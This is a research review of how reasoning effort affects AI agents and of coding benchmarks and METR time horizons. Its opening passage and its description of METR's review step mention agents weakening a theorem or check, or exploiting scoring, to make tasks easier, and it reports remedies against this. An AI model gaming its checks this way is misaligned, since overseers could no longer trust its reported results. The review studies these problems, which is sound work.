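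A more reliable remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the check. In AlphaProof Code, people guide the writing of the specification, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved version, so the agents writing the proofs can't make their task easier by weakening the theorem. Any mistakes in the approved version remain, so the method works only as well as the human review. For ordinary coding agents, *AgentSWE* proposes using harnesses to verify claims of completion and rewarding success on unseen cases during training, but it has not yet tested either.

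Agents do not always take shortcuts. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it never caught Claude adding unjustified assumptions or taking any other shortcut. When a mistake in the definitions had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version, even though the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct still recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model. It found most of the problems in its own project only after building a tool that made the work easier for people to review.

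## Do agents perform worse when explicit reasoning is switched off?

In most comparisons, agents perform worse without explicit reasoning, although an agent that can run tests and read error messages might need less of it than a model that has to answer alone. Qwen3 models usually gain 2 to 9 percentage points on tool-use benchmarks when thinking is on, and coding and office agents tend to improve at higher effort settings. But thinking has made models worse at picking tools from a large catalogue, and one of the strongest models of late 2026 completes more than half of a set of office tasks while writing almost no separate reasoning.

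### What a fair test keeps the same

A fair test changes only the thinking mode and keeps the weights, harness, tools, tasks and budget the same. The comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 on formal planning tasks does not isolate the effect of the thinking mode because the two models have different weights and training.

The budget is the hardest part to equalise. Giving both modes the same number of tokens tests whether thinking is a good use of a limited budget, since the thinking agent has fewer tokens left for actions. Giving both the same number of actions tests whether thinking helps at all, but the thinking agent then uses more computation.

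The harness also matters, because some harnesses delete a model's reasoning after each step and others keep it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to archive log files while obeying restrictions. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 12.7 points but made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B. Tests that use a harness that discards reasoning can therefore underestimate how much reasoning helps some models.

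Even with all this held constant, training can distort the result. A model run with thinking off may still have been trained on reasoning traces, and Liu and Honavar showed that some thinking behaviour can carry over into the non-thinking mode. Developers may also train one mode better than the other for a given task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports coding results with thinking off, in a set-up that closely resembles the model's training environment, and function-calling results with thinking on. Switching modes on such a model would measure the effects of its training as well as the value of thinking.

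An agent can also reason in the ordinary text between its tool calls. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' visible actions into kinds, such as planning and interpreting results. Interpretation's share of these actions was highest with reasoning off, and it fell on all five sets of tasks when reasoning was set to low. The agents evidently interpreted their tool results at both settings, and the setting partly determined whether they did so in visible text or in explicit reasoning. A score measured with reasoning off can therefore overstate how well an agent works without reasoning.

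### The same weights with thinking on and off

Qwen3 provides the best-matched results because each model can run with explicit reasoning on or off. *VitaBench* (2025) tests agents on tasks from consumer apps. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) includes scores on BFCL, a test of function calling, and τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents web search, a code interpreter and a file reader, and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) had models search a catalogue of more than 16,000 programming interfaces and list the ones a task needed.

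The last two rows of the table come from SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that tests coding agents on recent problems from software repositories. These rows are not a matched comparison, because Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking are different models.

| Date | Model | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-32B | *VitaBench*, mean of four groups | 11.2 | 15.4 | Same |
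| Nov 2025 | Qwen3-8B | BFCL v3 | 59.8 | 68.2 | Same |
| Nov 2025 | Qwen3-32B | BFCL v3 | 62.8 | 70.4 | Same |
| Nov 2025 | Qwen3-32B | τ-bench, retail | 40.0 | 48.7 | Same |
| Nov 2025 | Qwen3-32B | τ-bench, airline | 20.0 | 28.0 | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen3-8B | GAIA | 15.2 | 21.8 | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen3-32B | GAIA | 20.6 | 23.0 | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 10.5 | 13.0 | Same |
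| Jan 2026 | Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 8.0 | 15.0 | Same |
| Sept 2026 | Qwen3-14B | Tool selection (F1) | 44.3 | 39.2 | Same |
| Sept 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Tool selection (F1) | 42.3 | 38.8 | Same |
| Sept 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Tool selection (F1) | 46.1 | 26.8 | Same |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 / K2 Thinking | SWE-rebench, January | 37.9 | 43.8 | **Different** |
| Feb 2026 | Kimi K2.5 / K2 Thinking | SWE-rebench, February | 58.5 | 57.4 | **Different** |

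Agents did better with thinking on in every matched comparison except on tool selection, though some of the gaps are small. The 32B model's gain on GAIA is four of 165 questions, which could easily be chance.

Żywot and colleagues also tested the models without tools, which makes it possible to separate what Qwen3-8B gains from thinking and from tools.

| Test | Neither | Thinking only | Tools only | Both |
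|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 4.8 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| MuSiQue | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 18.3 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.5 |

On tasks where the model mostly lacked facts, tools helped much more than thinking. In competition mathematics, thinking doubled the score and tools added little. On the science questions, tools lowered the score, apparently because the model relied on poor search results instead of correct information it already had, and thinking did not prevent this.

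Results for the same coding agent with reasoning on and off are harder to find. When *VitaBench* appeared, DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 could call tools only with thinking off, so they couldn't be tested with tools in both modes. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led SWE-rebench without its reasoning mode, ahead of GPT-5 at medium and high effort. A coding agent can therefore do very well with the mode off, but the leaderboard has no entry for Sonnet 4.5 with it on. The two Kimi models swapped places within a month, so their rankings also provide little evidence about the effect of thinking.

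### More effort on coding tasks

Most of the evidence for coding compares levels of reasoning effort, and even the lowest level may include some reasoning. Results vary a lot by model. In December 2025, SWE-rebench reported that high effort nearly doubled the share of problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved. Two months earlier, GPT-5 had solved 49.0% of problems at least once in five attempts at medium effort and 47.1% at high effort, a difference of about one problem.

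One reason may be that the two GPT-5 settings were fairly similar. At medium effort the model reasoned in about 58% of its steps, using 714 tokens on average, and at high effort in 62%, using 1,053. The harness may also have reduced performance at high effort. SWE-rebench suspected that GPT-5 at this setting relied on its earlier reasoning, which the harness did not keep at the time.

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses on 83 real bugs, with the same limit on requests at each effort level. In separate tasks, the agent had to repair a bug from a description of its symptoms, write a test that exposes it, or review the code change that introduced it and name the responsible lines.

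| Task | Low | Medium | High | Cost per run, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 59.0% | 65.9% | 67.1% | $0.26 to $0.92 |
| Write a test | 63.5% | 64.3% | 70.3% | $0.19 to $0.46 |
| Find the faulty lines (F1) | 33.7% | 32.3% | 31.9% | $0.12 to $0.47 |

High effort produced 20 more repairs than low effort in 249 runs, at about three and a half times the cost. It did not help agents find the faulty lines. An agent can run a repair or a test to see whether it behaves as intended, but it has no way to check in the repository whether it has named the right lines, so it has less feedback to use in further reasoning. The reference answers also depend partly on human judgement about which lines caused a bug.

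### The application-building study

The largest effect of reasoning effort comes from *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, July 2026). In this study, agents built the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. A person then checked 14 features and reported any fault to the agent without suggesting a fix.

With Claude Opus 4.7, 5 of 18 applications (28%) worked perfectly on the first attempt at the "High" setting, and 16 of 18 (89%) did at "xHigh". Correction requests fell from 16 to 3, and the median cost rose by only 9–29%, depending on the set-up.

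These totals exclude runs with a short instruction, added later, to make the interface look polished. With that instruction, only 1 of 6 applications worked the first time at either setting. Including those runs changes the figures to 25% and 71%, which is still a large gain. The more ambitious interfaces gave the agent more opportunities for error, and higher effort did not compensate for this.

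It is less clear that longer reasoning produced the improvement. In the basic set-up, the median run wrote about 46,000 output tokens at High and 45,000 at xHigh. But these totals include work done after corrections, and High runs needed more corrections. First attempts may therefore have involved more reasoning at xHigh than at High, even though the totals are similar.

Mehta also gave some agents a browser tool for testing the running application. The tool raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh without improving how well the application worked. This result is evidence against that tool, but not against external checks in general. Across all 90 runs, 55 of the 100 first-attempt failures concerned installing, building or starting the software, and a browser can't test an application that hasn't started. At xHigh, all six basic runs were perfect, so the tool couldn't have improved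 on them.

The human evaluator also ran the applications in a different computing environment from the agents, so even a thorough test by an agent might have missed faults that appeared only in the evaluator's environment. Careful reasoning about where the software would run could still prevent such faults. Mehta suggests that testing the container build, the packaged version of the application, could have caught many of the failures.

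The study involved one application and one human grader, and both settings had reasoning on. It shows that extra effort can improve results even near the top of the range, but it doesn't show how Opus 4.7 would perform with thinking off.

### An agent that hardly reasons

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test with current models. Its agents handle email, chat, calendars and files during a simulated office workday, alongside coworkers played by another model. Nine models ran the same 100 tasks at two effort levels, with the same tools and instructions.

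| Model | Tasks passed, low effort | Tasks passed, highest effort tested | Reasoning tokens per run | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.1% | 68.2% | 6 to 9,637 | 22 to 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.7% | 57.3% | 2,571 to 71,745 | 18 to 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 48.0% | 55.3% | 11,101 to 41,299 | 36 to 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.7% | 50.0% | 112 to 20,540 | 34 to 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 47.0% | 751 to 42,737 | 16 to 47 |
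| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 33.3% | 35.0% | 2,545 to 7,216 | 29 to 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 3,909 to 25,528 | 18 to 35 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.8% | 18.2% | 1,848 to 11,124 | 19 to 34 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | 16.0% | 17.7% | 11,666 to 25,676 | 37 to 44 |

Only the gains for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are statistically significant on their own. But all nine models improved, and the chance of that would be only 1 in 512 if effort made no difference and the results were independent. More effort therefore probably has a modest general benefit.

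At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged six reasoning tokens per run, with none reported in 233 of its 288 runs, yet it passed as many tasks as Gemini 4 Carbon did with about 41,000. A strong model can evidently complete many tasks of 20 or so turns without a separate chain of thought. Astra could still write text between tool calls, and its actions and their results stayed in the history, so it could reason step by step in writing. It may also have learned in training to do in a few steps what earlier models had to spell out.

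The same model gained 13 points at maximum effort, but it also took more than twice as many turns, so some of the gain may come from reading more files or messages rather than from more reasoning. Gemini 4 Carbon is a cleaner test because its reasoning nearly quadrupled while its number of turns hardly changed. It gained 7.3 points, which is not significant on its own.

Several runs at a cheaper, low-effort setting can sometimes replace one run at maximum effort. With GPT-6.2 Astra, three low-effort runs cost about $1.29, and at least one of them succeeded on 69.6% of tasks, while a single maximum-effort run cost $2.28 and succeeded on 68.2%. The approach fails for Opus 5.5, where at least one of three low-effort runs succeeded on only 37.5% of tasks, compared with 47.0% for one maximum-effort run. Repeated runs also require a way to recognise the successful one, and in an office the failed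 runs would already have taken actions such as sending emails.

### A few careful calls or many hasty ones

Thinking can reduce the number of tool calls an agent needs. Żywot and colleagues built a second system in which one Qwen3-8B model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands searches, code and files to three sub-agents. When they turned on the orchestrator's thinking, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1 and the GAIA score rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. Making fewer calls saved almost as much time as the thinking took, so the system needed only 0.6 seconds more per question.

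One GAIA question asks what a character says in an online video. With thinking switched off, the orchestrator called a video-analysis tool that did not exist, got an empty result, and repeated the call until it had used all 15 turns. With thinking on, it noticed that it had no such tool, searched the web once, and found the line.

Turning on thinking only in the sub-agents, which have little left to plan when given a narrow instruction, helped much less. It raised the GAIA score to 15.8%, did not reduce the number of calls, and added 6.1 seconds per question. The paper's text describes this setting as harmful on GAIA, but its table shows the improvement.

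Making fewer tool calls can hurt performance. In the GSM-Agent tests, DeepSeek-V3 failed largely because it hardly searched. Żywot and colleagues describe similar failures caused by thinking. The orchestrator sometimes worked out an answer in its reasoning and never called the tool it needed, or treated a source as inaccessible without trying to open it. At other times it worded a search to confirm an existing assumption. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Skipping tools can also be right. With thinking on, the orchestrator stopped using tools altogether on the AIME problems, and its score rose from 20% to 55%.

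The *ToolSearcher* results are harder to reconcile with the idea that thinking improves the choice of tools. The tools Qwen3-32B selected were as likely to be needed with thinking on as with it off, but it found only 40% of the needed tools with thinking on, compared with 47.5% with it off. Dai and colleagues suggest that untrained reasoning can lead the search away from the functions a task requires. Finding the right interfaces among thousands of similar ones is also a different problem from choosing among three familiar tools.

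Both parts of Qwen3.6-27B's score fell by roughly 40%, possibly because many runs ended without a usable list, for instance when the thinking hit a length limit. The drop may therefore exaggerate how much worse the model's choices became.

Dai and colleagues also trained a version of their own system to write a reasoning step before each search. With Qwen3-4B, this lowered F1 from 53.1% to 49.6%, although the share of exactly correct lists rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.1%. The reasoning often just paraphrased the request, and training had not rewarded the model for making it more useful.

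### When checking does not stop

Agents can also put extra effort into checking work they have already finished. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, agents used some of the additional reasoning for verification, but on other tasks they used it to retrieve information or interpret results. Żywot and colleagues also warn that excessive reasoning can lead to repeated, unproductive tool calls.

If an agent has only its own judgement to rely on, more checks do not necessarily bring it closer to a correct result. Suppose each check repairs a share *c* of wrong results and spoils a share *b* of right ones. If the chance of an error is *e* before a check, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b* afterwards. With *e* at 10%, *c* at 50% and *b* at 2%, the first three checks reduce the error rate to 6.8%, 5.3% and 4.5%. Further checks can't bring it below *b*/(*b* + *c*), or 3.8%, because at that rate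 each check spoils as many results as it repairs. The agent can't tell when it has reached this point, whereas a passing test would at least give it a reason to stop.

The cost of each check also grows as the run gets longer, because every call to the model includes the whole history. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1.64 million over 40. Caching makes rereading cheaper but not free. In Mehta's study, the browser tool raised the median number of tokens reread from 2.3 million to 5.3 million at High and 7.0 million at xHigh, which explains most of its extra cost.

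A step limit prevents endless checking but can also cut off useful work. SWE-rebench raised its limit from 80 to 160 steps to give GPT-5 at high effort more room for tests and unusual cases, but the share of problems solved rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. It dropped the limit in February 2026 because newer models no longer got stuck in endless loops. Excessive checking is more likely to waste money than to keep these models from finishing.

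### Which tasks benefit

Explicit reasoning helps most when an agent has to combine several facts, choose an approach or work out why something failed, and less when the next action is obvious. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes an agent trained to reason only when it needs to. Its task was to make violet paint in a simulated laboratory. It first reasoned about which colours to mix and planned the steps. When its attempt to pick up a liquid failed, it reasoned briefly again and decided to pour the paint instead. After the first pour succeeded, it poured the second colour and mixed the two without further reasoning.

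The effect of reasoning is also mixed for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking improved perception and planning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but significantly lowered their success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

More reasoning does little to help agents decide not to act. In the office simulation, some checks require an action, such as informing a colleague, and others forbid one, such as sharing a secret. Barres and colleagues found that higher effort reduced failures by 30% on the first kind but only 10% on the second. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that did not exist. The agent correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin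 of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, which suggests that the agent needed to know that making no change was acceptable.

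## What do agentic coding benchmarks show?

Coding agents can now resolve nearly all the issues in the best-known software repair benchmark, and the strongest have rebuilt whole programs of many thousands of lines. These results are good evidence of which tasks agents can complete when success is measured by automatic tests. They are weaker evidence of how the agents completed them, or of how well agents handle work that no test can score.

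### From a repository issue to a score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, all of which the projects' developers have already fixed. For each one, the agent gets the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. The agent doesn't get the tests that came with the developers' fix.

Suppose a user had reported the `parse_date` fault on GitHub, and a developer had repaired the function and added a test for "03/04/2025" that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The project also has tests that passed both before and after the repair, such as one checking that the function rejects an empty string. The scoring program applies the agent's patch in an isolated container, runs both groups of tests, and counts the issue as resolved only if they all pass.

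OpenAI released the Verified set in August 2024, after human experts had reviewed every task. The table shows some results from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on 1 September 2026, grouped by how long a task would take a person. Vals AI tests most models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness whose only tool is a command line.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
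|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |

Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated. Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by three tasks, which could easily be chance, and DeepSeek did better on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. Progress on those tasks since Opus 4.5 is far too large to be chance. But 455 of the 500 tasks would take less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model handles long tasks.

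The harness can matter more than the choice among the best models. GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% of tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex, a difference of 31 tasks, while the top seven models differ by only ten. Codex runs averaged less than two minutes, compared with about seven in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, so some of the difference may come from settings that limit how long the agent works.

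### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Tests that a developer wrote for one repair can misjudge another. They are too strict if they require a detail that isn't in the issue. For example, if the developer's test for `parse_date` checks for the error message "Unrecognised date", a correct repair with a different message will fail. Like any partial verifier, the tests can also pass an incorrect repair. Expert review makes these faults less common, but a reviewer can't foresee every patch an agent might write.

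Faulty tests make scores near the top hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks. If the tests for those tasks reject correct patches, 97% is the highest score an agent can get using only the issue and the code. To score higher, an agent would have to guess details missing from the issue or have seen the original fix.

Lenient tests are a problem at any score. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written by a software engineer, attributes a similar figure to a follow-up study by METR. If the same share held for Claude Opus 5, maintainers would accept its patches for slightly under half of the issues. But the figure dates from before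 April 2026, and newer models may write cleaner code.

The original fixes have been public since 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorized a fix can write the right patch without working out what caused the fault, and still get the same score. SWE-rebench reduces this risk by using recent issues. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 32 points lower on SWE-rebench than the 70.0% it scored on SWE-bench Verified. The gap shrank to less than 12 points in February, so much of the January gap probably reflects which problems the leaderboard happened to include, rather than memorized fixes.

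### What a run's record can add

A benchmark score does not measure how an agent plans or checks its work. An agent could repair `parse_date` by finding every use of the function and planning a change that suits them all, by trying date patterns until its own test passed, or by copying the fix from memory. All these runs would get the same score. In the comparison by Chen, Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same, although only Opus usually wrote new tests.

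In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much text agents worked with on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,500 tokens in successful runs and 15,600 in failed ones. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were about 8,900 and 17,600. Whole conversations generally stayed under 20,000 tokens, a small part of what current models can read at once.

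The researchers conclude that agents succeed by dividing the work into short steps rather than by reasoning about a large amount of code. That seems right for these runs, but the two models solved only 30% and 15% of the tasks, presumably the easier ones. The failed runs have longer records, but length may not be the cause of failure, since an agent stuck on a hard issue keeps reading files and trying things.

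Raju and colleagues also gave models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed changing, and had them write the whole patch in one reply. GPT-5-nano, which solved 31% of the tasks as an agent, solved none this way, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7%. They interpret this as a failure to reason about long inputs, but the models also had no tools. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. An agent that made such a mistake would get an error message and could try again. The experiment is at least as good evidence for the value of feedback as for the difficulty of long inputs.

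The leading models of late 2026 use many more tokens. Vals AI lists about 512,000 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.09 million for Claude Opus 5. These totals probably count the history again each time the model rereads it. If we assume that a run makes 50 calls and its history grows evenly, a total of 512,000 tokens corresponds to a final history of about 20,000, and 1.09 million to about 44,000. On that assumption, these runs may not be much longer than those Raju and colleagues measured, and runs that short may require little planning.

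### Rebuilding a whole program

Other benchmarks require more work before the final test. Terminal-Bench gives the agent command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or configuring a server, and then tests the final state of the machine. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes much larger tasks, in which the agent has to write a complete copy of an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The agent can run the original to see how it behaves. The copy must produce exactly the same output as the original in a series of tests, and the agent never sees some of them, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers.

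The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and compression. One of them, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark with METR, believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though such estimates are uncertain. The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. On one of the largest programs, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

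The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the new benchmark, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard are not comparable with the 56%, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses only two programming languages per target. It also allows each attempt ten billion tokens and seven days. The original tests usually allowed only one billion tokens, but they had no time limit, and the 19-day run would exceed the new one.

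MirrorCode is better evidence than SWE-bench of whether agents can organise long work. The 40 commands of gotree have to share code and data formats, so a poor early decision can cause trouble much later. But the original program is an excellent external verifier, because the agent can run both programs on the same input, compare the outputs, and fix whatever differs. It can also build one command at a time and reorganise the code when the structure no longer works, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Most software projects have no finished version to compare with, and someone first has to decide what the program should do.

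Memorisation could help here too, since the targets are open-source programs whose code the models have probably seen. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

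MirrorCode's scores depend on which programs Epoch AI chose. METR instead uses a four-stage method to express an agent's ability as a time horizon, measured in human working time. This should make results easier to compare across tasks.

1. **Human times.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, typically about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours.
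2. **Agent runs.** The researchers choose a suitable harness on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens.
3. **Review.** Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and several reviewers decide whether to change the result. The researchers also check whether the agent had enough tokens.
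4. **Curve fitting.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where *α* reflects the agent's ability and *β* determines how quickly success declines. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by *β*. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *α*/*β*.

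Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* is 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. For an 80% chance of success, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or 1.39. The task must then be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

Because the curve has only two parameters, METR can't fit the 50% and 80% horizons independently. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that an agent can get better at tasks it rarely solves and end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes on hard tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks even if the agent does as well on them as before.

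The horizon refers to the time humans take to do a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's contractors are also new to the task, and an engineer who already knows the project would often need less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that engineer does in a day. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole.

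### The trend through November 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many of the old ones. The table shows how the 50% horizons changed for models that METR measured on both sets.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
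| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model itself had not changed. METR also moved to new software for running the tests, but this had little effect. Horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

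The new set still had too few long tasks for the strongest models. It had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed humans on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

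In November, METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year. This doubling time is within January's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so it does not show that progress has sped up.

METR's time horizon update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

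The first result is harder to interpret, though it sounds worse for the models, because Newsroom America does not mention how many designs the staff read or how often they would find a human colleague's design useful. The philosophy task includes a comparison with people. Both tasks lack the quick feedback of coding, where a model can run a program to find out whether it works. METR's staff can't review a proposed evaluation after every change. This also makes reinforcement learning difficult, because nobody can automatically compute a reward for a good research idea. An agent could therefore have a very long time horizon on software tasks and still be bad at deciding which software to write.

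### How reliable are the horizons?

The rate of growth seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR's method leaves out failed human attempts, although a person who gave up after three hours might have needed six. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%.

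One would expect this if the error is similar for all tasks. If every human time were 2.3 times too short, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the trend. For example, METR may have hired stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

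Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for the agent by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and their horizons predicted held-out results better. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

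This mostly affects how to read the older part of the trend. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, in the region where difficulty rises little with human time, so a small gain in ability produces a large jump in horizon. Current models are well past that region. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they recommend checking how difficulty relates to human time whenever someone adds longer tasks, since the relationship might flatten again.

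Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for strong models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. When a model solves nearly all tasks, only a few failures determine where its fitted curve crosses 50%.

Extrapolating the trend is even riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the data. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

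Across six runs per task, an agent tends to solve a given task every time or not at all, which its horizon doesn't reflect. GPT-5 did so on most tasks near its horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all runs by a model on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

Zhao also cites a reanalysis of how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This horizon was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary one. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84% chance of success on each run, which would make the horizon almost seven times shorter with the slope in the earlier example. Agents are therefore more consistent than the curve alone would suggest, and an agent that has solved a task once will probably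 solve it again.

The curve also can't show what happens during a run. Zhao proves that a risk of failure that rises as the agent works could produce the same curve as the half-life model's constant risk. Zhao then gave two open reasoning models a task with steps that a program could check, at one length and at twice that length. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on the same first steps when the task was longer. The longer task's prompt contained longer lists, which seem to have been the largest single cause. So a long task can be harder from the start, before errors build up.

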